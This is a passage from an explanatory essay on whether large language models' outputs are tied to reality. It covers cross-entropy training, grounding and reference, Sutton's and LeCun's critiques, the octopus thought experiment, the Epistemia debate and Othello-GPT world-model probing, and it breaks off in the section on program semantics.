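# Whether large language models are forced to follow reality, and what grounds their outputs in the world

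## How language models are trained and what a constraint from reality is

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and calculates what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. People ask them about drug doses, case law and yesterday's news, and the answers are often right. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers disagree about whether anything forces the answers to be right. A person who misjudges a step on the stairs falls. Critics argue that a language model, which learns from text, faces no similar constraint that makes it follow the facts. Others reply that the facts shaped the text, so a program that predicts the text well enough will also follow the facts.

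The quarrel turns on how the training works, and the part that matters most is simple enough to check with a pocket calculator.

### Next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, the usual vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, of which 30 to 40 per cent are parts of words. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) uses "language model" in the strict sense of a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To produce a sentence, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again.

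The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. The first stage of training, pretraining, sets them. Developers gather trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web, with books, computer code, scientific papers and encyclopedias added. They run the model over this corpus, and at each position a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The average over the corpus is the cross-entropy loss:

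loss = average of −ln p(next token | the tokens before it)

During pretraining, the program shifts every weight slightly after each batch of text, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. The penalty depends only on the model's probabilities and the text, and includes no measure of whether the text is true.

### The capital of Australia

Suppose that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times in a corpus, followed by "Canberra", the correct answer, in 70% of cases and by "Sydney" in 30%. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 has a loss of 0.36 nats when the next word is Canberra and 1.20 when it is Sydney, for an average of 0.61. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has a loss of only 0.01 nats when the next word is Canberra, but 4.61 when it is Sydney. Its average loss is 1.39 nats, more than twice as high, even though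 its prediction is closer to the truth.

No other prediction gives an average loss below 0.61. If p is Canberra's share of the corpus and q is the probability the model gives it, the average loss is −p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q). Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p, so the model minimizes its loss by predicting true and false answers in the proportions in which they appear in the corpus.

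Swapping the proportions, so that most of the corpus names Sydney, gives these average costs in nats:

| Prediction | Corpus with 70% Canberra, 30% Sydney | Corpus with 30% Canberra, 70% Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as the corpus | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 on Canberra | 1.39 | 3.23 |
| 0.99 on Sydney | 3.23 | 1.39 |

The two columns are mirror images. Swapping the city names leaves the arithmetic unchanged, because nothing in it marks either city as the real capital. The loss measures agreement with the text, so a false majority in the text shifts the best prediction towards the falsehood as much as a true majority of the same size would shift it towards the truth.

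*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) states this result in general form. If a model could represent any function, its loss would be lowest when its probabilities equalled the frequencies in the corpus. A token's frequency after a given string is the number of times it follows that string, divided by the number of times the string occurs. Izzo compared these frequencies with the probabilities given by Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public, on a sample balanced by how long the strings were and how often they occurred. For about a fifth of the strings, even the largest gap between the model's probabilities and the corpus frequencies was negligible. For the rest the gap varied, and for a long tail of strings it was wide.

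Part of the reason is that a string of twenty tokens or more seldom occurs twice, even in an enormous corpus, so the corpus shows only one continuation for it, with a frequency of 100%. Izzo estimates that only about 1% of positions in the training text are exceptions. At almost every position, then, there is no 70/30 split to copy, and a model given a new string has to predict from what it learned in other passages. The Canberra calculation shows exactly what the loss rewards, but not what a model learns in reaching a low loss. The more interesting arguments are about what it learns.

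That example is also made up. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that language models rarely get capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. They still describe pretraining as optimising plausibility rather than correctness, and they prove that it would produce some falsehoods even from a corpus with no errors. For example, a model can give a false birthday for someone whose birthday no document mentions, because it has learned what birthdays look like and a date in the right format is a plausible continuation.

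Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares two prompts. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with Neil Armstrong, and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with the Shire. The first continuation is true because of an event on the Moon, while the second is right only because Tolkien wrote it that way. In both cases the model works out which words are likely to follow. Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and so could never have beliefs. The 2024 note rejects that reading because the description fits the bare model, which few people use.

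### What developers add afterwards

A pretrained model continues text and won't necessarily answer a question, so developers usually train it next on sample dialogues and worked solutions until its outputs take that form. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. Further training mostly uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when they earn a high score. Reinforcement learning methods differ most importantly in where the score comes from.

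In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions supply the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check supplies the score instead, such as a unit test that code must pass or a program that checks proofs. Once the model is in use, developers can connect it to tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter, whose results become part of the text the model predicts from.

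Not every model goes through all of these stages. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with verifiable rewards instead of RLHF, because every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous right answer that a program could check. This avoided the errors that a learned judge would make. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another recent open model, whose developers used both preferences and verifiable rewards but left tool use out of the reinforcement learning because the tool servers could not keep up. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the subject, explains that reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes some of the time. How well pretraining taught the model the facts therefore still matters in the finished product.

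### Three ways to be tied to the facts

A constraint from reality, in the broadest sense, is any way the world limits what a model outputs. People who ask whether models are "forced to follow reality" may be asking whether a model's words refer to anything, whether facts shaped its weights, or whether a fact can change its answer now. These questions have different answers, even for a single sentence.

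*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) uses the example sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The sentence could come from a calibrated laboratory instrument, whose logs and reference standards can expose a faulty reading. It could also come from a language model that has only text to go on and produces the figure because similar figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence would be true under the same condition in both cases.

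The first issue is reference, the relation between a word and the thing it is about. The instrument's report is about lead because people built the device to measure lead and labelled its output accordingly. It is less clear whether the model's sentence is also about lead or only appears to be. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two cases. In one, ants crawling over sand happen to leave a pattern that resembles the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, a logic student named Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has made a false claim about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved the result. A word can therefore refer even when the sentence is false. If the model is more like Luke than the ants, its sentence is about lead even when the figure is badly wrong, so showing that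 its words refer does not show that they are accurate.

Reference is one part of grounding, which is whatever connects words or internal states to things in the world. The modern discussion goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how symbols that a machine handles only by formal rules could be connected to what they stand for. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that language models get around this problem without solving it, because people had already connected the words to things before the models processed them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) repeats a list of five kinds of grounding by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. Someone who calls a model ungrounded may therefore mean that it has no eyes or hands (sensorimotor) or that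 its words are about nothing (referential). Adding a camera would help with the first problem but might make no difference to the second.

Inherited constraint is the influence that facts had on a model's weights during training, through text whose writers had observed and checked what they wrote. Chemists wrote many of the reports in the training text after measuring things, repeating the measurements and throwing out readings that made no sense. The model picked up some of the results of that care, which is why the text-only model writes 3.2 mg and not 3.2 tonnes. Inherited constraint can be strong, but here it concerns only laboratory samples in general, because no chemist had written about this one. Text can also carry other influences just as well. Reynolds points out that a model trained on a large body of propaganda would inherit the effects of whatever kept the propaganda going.

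We can test whether a fact affects the answer now by supposing that the fact were different. If the bottle had held 5.1 mg, the instrument would have shown 5.1, but the text-only model, given the same prompt, would have assigned exactly the same probabilities as before, including to 3.2. So even if 3.2 is correct, it is correct by luck. An answer is truth-tracking when it is connected to the facts in such a way that it would tend to differ if they did. The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge on conditions of this kind in 1981. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely, for the kind of support that lets one expect a success to survive checks and changed circumstances.

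Instruments drift, but a laboratory's measurements stay accurate over the years because someone weighs a standard, notices the discrepancy and recalibrates. This is live correction, a working path by which a new mismatch between an answer and the facts is noticed and changes the answer. Putting the instrument's reading in the model's prompt connects the model to this particular bottle without changing its weights. Whether a fact can affect the model's answer therefore depends on the whole set-up around the model, not just its weights.

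A system can have almost any combination of the three. A bathroom scale responds to the weight on it now but has learned nothing from anyone. When a model names Canberra as Australia's capital, many accurate documents have shaped the weights behind its answer, and Mandelkern and Linzen see some reason, though no decisive one, to think that its word refers to the city. But if Australia moved its capital tomorrow, a model without a search tool would still answer "Canberra". Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with a cutoff in September 2024, so it was almost a year out of date at release.

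### Four views

Most of what people have written on the subject falls under one of four views.

1. Nothing in the training makes a model follow the world: Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), that such models predict what a person would say and not what will happen.
2. Predicting text requires a model of the world: Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it.
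3. People supply the tie: Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word's history of use, which runs back through its speakers to the thing itself, may be enough to make a model's words refer.
4. The tie depends on correction: Reynolds grants that a model's words may refer and that its training text carries the effects of old corrections, and holds that it can be put right about a new error only where a working path runs from the facts to the answer.

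Sutton and Sutskever contradict each other. The other two views are mostly about different things, and one can hold both, as Reynolds nearly does. In practice, the four views differ on a few questions whose answers are partly empirical. The first is how firmly perception and action tie human beliefs to the facts, since a model can't get a firmer tie from its training text than the people who wrote it had. The second is whether a lower prediction loss favours true statements over false ones once a model has to generalise, which the Canberra sum doesn't settle. The third is what RLHF and verifiable rewards actually reward, and the fourth is what, if anything, can still correct a model after its weights have stopped changing.

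## The view that nothing makes language models follow the world

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, is the best-known defender of the view that nothing ties language models to the world. He thinks of an agent's life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and of knowledge as claims about what will follow in that stream if the agent does a particular thing. An agent can test such a claim by acting and seeing what happens. Sutton objects that a language model learns from a record of what people did and said, so it has no way to test claims like this.

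### Sutton's argument and Patel's replies

In September 2025, Sutton argued to Patel that people have a model of the world, but that language models don't gain one by imitating them. He said of language models, "They don't have the ability to predict what will happen." A language model that has read many weather forecasts predicts what a forecaster would write, but it doesn't find out the next day whether it rained, as a forecaster does. Patel objected that next-token prediction is literally prediction, with an update whenever the next token is a surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, the thing it should say, and not the world's response.

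Sutton and Patel are describing different stages. During pretraining, the model takes no actions and learns only from text that already exists. In a chat transcript it has to predict both speakers, so it also learns from how the other person replied. Some of the text isn't anyone's opinion. In a log of river levels, for example, the next number came from a gauge. So Patel is right that pretraining involves prediction and something to check it against, but the check is always against a written record, and the model can't measure a different river. Sutton's description fits better once a chatbot is in use, because the next token it produces is then an action.

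Sutton's larger complaint is that a language model has no goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the agent's earlier beliefs can turn out right or wrong. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say and therefore no ground truth. Patel suggested that next-token prediction is the goal. Sutton replied, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." Patel conceded that next-token prediction is not a goal about the external world.

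Sutton used the point against a popular plan to give a model a sensible starting belief (a "prior") through pretraining and then improve it through experience. He said that a prior is a guess about something, and that language models have nothing for the guess to be about.

This view goes too far. As the Canberra calculation shows, pretraining defines a best answer at every position, though "best" is judged by the text rather than the facts. Pretraining can also give a model a head start on the facts, even though its objective doesn't refer to them. Someone who has only read about Lisbon has never tested a belief about its streets, but on arrival will find the river sooner than someone who has read nothing about the city. Developers rely on this kind of head start when they follow pretraining with reinforcement learning.

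Finally, Sutton said that a model will not change in response to something unexpected in a conversation. Patel pointed out that a model will predict a user's likely reply if asked. A model working on a mathematics problem will also write that its approach was mistaken and start again. Sutton accepted that a model would answer a question about the user's reply, but denied that it had a prediction "in the substantive sense", because a real prediction must make the predictor adjust when it fails.

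Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a shop has moved. The chatbot gives the new address for the rest of that conversation, because the correction is now part of the text it predicts from, but it gives the old address to the next user who asks. The kind of adjustment Patel describes is real but ends with the conversation. Sutton means a change in the model's weights, which doesn't happen.

Patel's strongest example was mathematics. A model had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Patel asked why this could not extend to other fields. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of planning, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". He accepted that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and that developers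 do in some way give it that goal.

He conceded more here than he seemed to notice. If a language model can have a goal and a right answer in mathematics, then predicting tokens doesn't rule them out, and they are missing elsewhere because of how developers trained it. The disagreement is then about how far beyond mathematics such training can extend. A program can check a proof without any information from outside the computer, but no derivation will show whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Software is harder to classify, because a program running or crashing on an actual machine is an event in the world.

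### What Sutton says in 2026

Sutton later drew a different distinction in a 2026 speech, as The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports. He described discovery as variation (producing different options), evaluation (testing them) and selective retention (keeping what works). He said "ordinary" generative AI produces variants but can't tell which are good. He exempted systems that add a test, naming AlphaProof (Google DeepMind's theorem prover) and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) among them. Formal proofs can be checked for validity, and code can be run against tests.

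Claude Code is a language model with tools around it, so Sutton no longer treats the lack of any "better or worse" as a property of everything built on a language model. He still makes this criticism of models that learn mainly from human data. According to a Chinese-language report by 金 (2026), *强化学习之父*, he said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that such models have two central limits: they have no goal or reward, and they struggle to confirm for themselves whether something is true.

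Sutton hasn't changed his view of frozen weights. That same month, he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to work on an AI that learns in real time, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He co-founded the new company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton asked what keeps the knowledge in a large language model correct. He answered that people did a lot of post-training, made sure the knowledge was correct, and then froze it.

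Javed accepted in the same conversation that new context changes what a model predicts. He also agreed with the hosts that the code editor Cursor updates the weights of its autocomplete model from its users' behaviour, though in large batches pooled across many people. Updating a network on one example at a time tends to destroy what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable". His cure gives every weight its own learning rate, most of them tiny, and keeps adding new random units to try out during training. So by Sutton's own account, the frozen weights are an engineering problem that somebody may solve, not a limit inherent in predicting text.

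Sutton also expanded on the answer about mathematics. In games and proofs, the programmer already knows how each move changes the situation. Sutton said that no system in the field learns a model of such changes for itself and then plans with it. That is wrong as stated, because DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of chess, Go and Atari games and planned with it. Javed added the necessary qualification that no system does so with abstractions it has discovered itself. The abstractions matter to Sutton because, according to 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he thinks of a world model as something that could answer questions like "if I take this job, will I be happy?" rather than as a physics simulator.

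At a lecture at MIT in May, Sutton said we would have to see whether another approach eventually supersedes language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

### LeCun on the consequences of actions

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a related objection with less emphasis on reward. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system whose world model takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A planner tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one with the best predicted result. The model predicts an abstract summary of the next state and ignores details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun argues that an agent can't plan if it can't foresee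 the results of its actions, and that training on text does little to teach it to do so. By May 2026, he had raised more than a billion dollars for a laboratory that uses other methods, according to The Tech.

Text does describe many consequences. When a character in a novel drops a glass, the novel usually mentions the pieces, and a model has to predict that sentence. But few people write down how hard to grip a wet glass. LeCun's objection is therefore strongest for physical skills and much weaker for the kinds of facts people record.

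LeCun has also argued that longer answers are less likely to stay acceptable because errors accumulate. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of acceptable ones, that these errors are independent, and that no answer ever recovers. An answer of n tokens then stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. Models now write correct solutions many thousands of tokens long, so the assumptions must fail somewhere. Many tokens are nearly certain given those before them, and an answer can recover because current models often identify a mistake in their own text and try another step.

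### Which premises outlast pretraining

Sutton's three premises and LeCun's objection are true of different stages in a model's life:

| Premise | During pretraining | In training on outcomes | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts what people write, not what happens | True of most text, but not of logs and measurements | The model learns which actions succeed, and usually not what each will lead to | A tool can report what happened, and the model reads the report |
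| No answer counts as right | Only the next token in the corpus does | False wherever there is a check | True unless a person or a program checks |
| Unexpected events don't change the model | False | False | True of the weights, false of the current conversation |

The premise about goals applies mostly to pretraining. It doesn't hold for tasks where models are trained with verifiable rewards, though these models learn to pass the developer's tests, which may not measure quite what the developer wanted.

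The premise about prediction can still hold when models are trained to use tools. Developers commonly leave the tool's output out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, because the model didn't write it. Bowen Jin and colleagues did this with search results in *Search-R1* (2025) and found that it improved training. Their model learns when a search helps, but it isn't directly trained to predict what the search will return. LeCun and Sutton say that language models lack something close to this kind of prediction.

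No amount of training touches the last premise, since it concerns what happens after training stops.

### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. They define form as the marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is normally something outside language.

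"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) supports this view with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an undersea telegraph cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a home-made coconut catapult, it gets by with the kind of praise B used to send. Then A is attacked by a bear, reports having only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus can't give useful help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

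One of the story's two claims is a forecast that a system that learns only from form will fail when the situation is new enough. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the continuations were useless. Any current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears and sticks. Defenders of the story can reply that chatbots have read thousands of pages about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. That is fair, but it changes the forecast into one about how much text a learner needs and how much the new case differs from the old ones, which can be settled by experiments but not by the story.

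The other claim is that the octopus means nothing by its words, however well it performs. This claim is about reference, not accuracy, so good advice about bears doesn't refute it, and the claim can't show that the advice is unreliable. If the octopus had overheard hunters talking for a century, its advice might save A's life and still mean nothing by Bender and Koller's definition.

Bender and Koller also argue that a system that had read all the Java programs on GitHub but had never seen one run could not learn what the programs do. They consider the objection that many of those files contain unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a given input. They accept that a learner could get some of the meaning from the tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, in which case it has partial grounding and is no longer learning from form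 alone. A model trained by writing code, running it and getting a reward when the tests pass goes well beyond this exception, so the octopus argument does not cover it.

### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, apply Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to ChatGPT. Frankfurt's bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose without caring whether it is true, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater call bullshit "soft" if it involves only this indifference, and "hard" if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what he is doing. They argue that ChatGPT's outputs are at least soft bullshit, because the program is designed to produce text that looks as if a human wrote it. Whether the outputs are also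 hard bullshit depends on whether a program can have intentions, or something close to them.

They object to the word "hallucination" for the same reason. A person who hallucinates is someone who normally perceives things correctly. A language model works the same way whether its output is right or wrong, so calling its errors hallucinations suggests that a reliable process has broken down.

The argument is weakest where it infers unreliability from indifference to the truth. A bathroom scale has no concern for the truth, yet people trust it because its reading depends on their weight. Frankfurt's bullshitter is untrustworthy because his words depend on his purposes and would be the same whatever the facts were. Showing that a model is like the bullshitter rather than the scale requires showing what its outputs depend on, and its indifference doesn't settle that. Frankfurt's description fits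 a text-only model well when it reports 3.2 mg of lead in a bottle it has no access to. The description fits much less well when the same model names Canberra as Australia's capital, because that answer results from what many careful people wrote.

Outcome training further weakens the claim that nothing makes language models follow the world, because it rewards correct answers, though it has no obvious bearing on whether a model cares about being correct. Training models to give answers that people like might strengthen the claim.

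### Seven fault lines and Epistemia

The most systematic recent statement comes from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide human judgement into seven stages, match each with a stage in a language model, and find a "fault line" at every one:

- **Grounding:** people start from perception and a social setting, models from text.
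- **Parsing:** people take in a situation, while a model's software cuts a string into tokens and may split "therapist" into "the rapist".
- **Experience:** people draw on remembered events and an early sense of how objects and minds behave, models on statistical associations between words.
- **Motivation:** people have goals and emotions, and models have none of their own.
- **Causality:** people reason about causes, models from correlations.
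- **Metacognition:** people can notice that they are unsure and hold back, while a model must produce something.
- **Value:** people answer for their judgements and suffer from their errors.

On this view, human judgement is slow and biased, but people's errors meet resistance because "the world, other agents, and institutions continually push back". It also holds that language models lack this feedback loop.

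Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that in a language model "there is no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations". Both come from the same probability distribution, so a false output is not a malfunction. The output matches the facts only when the model's probabilities happen to coincide with them, or when something external, such as a search tool, constrains the output.

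They call the resulting condition Epistemia, in which plausible language replaces evaluation and readers feel they have knowledge though nobody has done the judging. Epistemia persists even when every answer is correct, so the claim is more about how people come to accept answers than about whether the answers follow the world.

In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026), Quattrociocchi asks how we would feel about a doctor who had never encountered a human body and had learned from millions of patient reports how a diagnosis usually sounds. He also describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and gave their reasons. The ratings were often similar, but the people referred to outside facts, earlier events and experience, whereas the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, such as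 which words tend to occur together.

The agreement between the models' ratings and people's is as interesting as the difference in their reasons. A model's stated reason is also generated text, and may reveal little about how the model produced the rating. People's explanations of their own judgements aren't reliable either. So the experiment shows that models and people explain their ratings differently, but not what the models' ratings depended on.

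Some of the fault lines are also drawn too sharply. A model must always produce tokens, but the tokens can be "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer that such words are only language and not a sign of the model's internal confidence. That depends on whether a model writes them more often when it would have been wrong, which researchers can measure.

### What a random walk can show

Much of the case rests on Quattrociocchi and colleagues' description of text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each token in the vocabulary is a node, and each link from one node to another has a probability learned from data. The program generates text by moving from token to token, drawing each next one at random according to these probabilities. Nothing in the graph marks a node as true, so on this view an apparent conclusion is only the point where the walk stopped.

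But a model's next step depends on the whole text so far, not just the last token, so the picture is exact only if each node is an entire text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many for training to learn a separate probability for each link. The network has to compute the probabilities as needed from what it has learned, and the picture leaves that computation out. The paper also calls the process ergodic, which means that it keeps returning to the states it can reach, but a text that only gets longer never returns to an earlier state.

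Even an exact version would leave the main question open. In the example of the bottle with 3.2 mg of lead, an engineer could replace the network with a small program that reads the laboratory's instrument, gives the displayed figure a probability of 99%, and spreads the last 1% over other figures. The program would then draw a figure at random, as before. Generation would still be a random walk, and the true and false figures would still come from a single distribution with no label separating them. Yet if the bottle held 5.1 mg, the program would give 5.1 the 99% probability, so its answers would match the true amount nearly all the time.

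A description that fits this program and a pure guesser equally well doesn't show which of them a language model resembles. The important words in the paper are "happens to coincide", because its pessimism would be justified if a model's probabilities agreed with the facts by accident. Inherited constraint means that at least some of the agreement is not accidental. Researchers have run experiments on models' internal representations of the world to study how strong that constraint is and whether anything inside the network treats true and false statements differently.

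### The reply in Beyond Epistemia

In *Beyond Epistemia* (July 2026), Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning but reject the comparison behind it. They agree that a model has no lived experience and takes no responsibility for what it produces, and that people can mistake fluent text for knowledge when nobody has checked it. But they find the random walk too coarse because it ignores the changing context and the layers of computation. They add that even a perfect account of the mechanism would not settle the text's value as knowledge, just as knowing how ink reaches paper doesn't settle whether a legal argument is sound.

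Their main objection is that the seven fault lines compare unequal things. The person has a body, colleagues, instruments, archives and institutions that catch mistakes, while the network is considered without its search tools, its users or the organisation that decides what to do with its answers. Much of the gap, they argue, comes from this setup. Individual people also mistake correlation for cause and feel sure when they shouldn't, and a good part of human reliability comes from written records, replication and hostile reviewers. The contrast shrinks if the person loses these supports or the model gains some of them.

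Cabitza and Colombo give the example of a clinician who uses a language model in two ways. In the first, the clinician asks the model directly. In the second, the same model works inside a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, shows them separately from the model's summary, displays conflicts between sources, and requires the clinician to verify and sign each statement before it enters the medical record. The network may be practically the same in both. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard additions like these as partial mitigations that can even make matters worse by giving the answers more authority. Cabitza and Colombo think this overlooks the change in how false statements get caught.

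Their argument is the stronger one, but it weakens the original view less than it may appear to. The original view still holds for the first arrangement, which is how a great many people use chatbots. In the second, the guideline and the clinician correct the model's output, so it gives no reason to think that the model follows the facts unaided. The second arrangement also works only if the clinician reads what they sign. Cabitza and Colombo themselves mention tiredness and institutional time pressure as reasons why people accept an answer that looks finished.

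## The view that predicting text requires a model of the world

Sutton's opponents agree that a language model learns from what people wrote, but argue that this is enough. When Patel asked Ilya Sutskever whether next-token prediction could only ever match human performance, Sutskever challenged the idea. He granted that the model learns statistics, but said it can't compress them well without capturing whatever in the world produces them, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote the text. In a Stanford talk the same year, *Inside OpenAI* (Stanford eCorner, 2023), he called prediction the way to "operationalize" understanding, or make it measurable.

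The argument depends heavily on compression. Suppose a corpus gives distances between 1,000 cities. A model that stored the distance for every pair separately would need 499,500 numbers. A model that stored a map would need two coordinates per city, or 2,000 numbers, and could also work out distances that no document gives. A network has a limited number of weights, so training should lead it to something like the map. Researchers call this a world model, meaning an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which the network can use for prediction.

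### A lift with five floors

Suppose a lift serves five floors, and a log records the direction of each one-floor trip, U for up or D for down, but not the floor. The lift starts at the bottom. Wherever it can go both ways, it is equally likely to go up or down.

A model that ignores the earlier letters can't do better than giving U and D a probability of 0.5 each, for an average loss of 0.69 nats. Using only the previous letter lowers the loss to 0.66. After a U, for example, the lift is equally likely to be on any of floors 2 to 5, and from floor 5 it can only go down, so the next letter is D with a probability of 5/8. A model that starts at 1, adds one for every U and subtracts one for every D always has the right floor. It predicts perfectly at the top and bottom, where a quarter of the trips begin. The other trips are random, so its average loss is three quarters of 0.69, or 0.52, which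 is the lowest possible.

The floor appears nowhere in the log, yet a model needs it to reach the lowest loss. Sutskever's argument applies the same reasoning to all text, and it has three requirements:

- **The text has to vary with the facts.** If the attendant made up the log at the end of the day, tracking the floor would not help. Where writers are mistaken, a model gains by predicting their mistakes.
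- **The model needs the capacity to hold the hidden state and update it.** Training also has to find weights that do this, which is easy for five floors and may not be for a city.
- **Shortcuts have to cost more than the real structure.** Four Us in a row always mean the top floor, so a model that only recognised such runs would get part of the benefit. Floors 2, 3 and 4 also give the same odds for the next letter, and a model that confused them would pay for it only later.

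Most of the experimental dispute is about shortcuts.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which earlier moves may have changed several times.

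In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "F4" and "D6", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained it on a set that excluded games opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

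The researchers used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, and learns to identify some fact about the input. Here, the probes learned to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% on a network with random weights. The comparison is necessary because a powerful probe might work out the board for itself from any record of the moves. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it to make predictions.

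To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe gave a board with one disc changed. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions it averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. They repeated this with 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal play, for which no game in the training data could have supplied the answers, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

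*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the result with a story. As you play Othello, a crow outside calls out moves that are nearly always legal. You then find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches your board. Reading the seeds corresponds to probing, and swapping one and listening for a different call corresponds to an intervention.

Later studies strengthened the finding. Li and colleagues had failed with linear probes, the simplest kind, which had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work if they classify discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, because the network predicts for each player in turn. They could then control the network's moves with simple vector arithmetic on its activations.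 Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board even from a network with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

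### Programs that the network never saw running

Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some of what programs do from text with unit tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to interpret the tests. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested this with Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. Each of their 500,000 training examples gave five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The model received the grids and commands only as tokens, and the text never showed the grid partway through a program.

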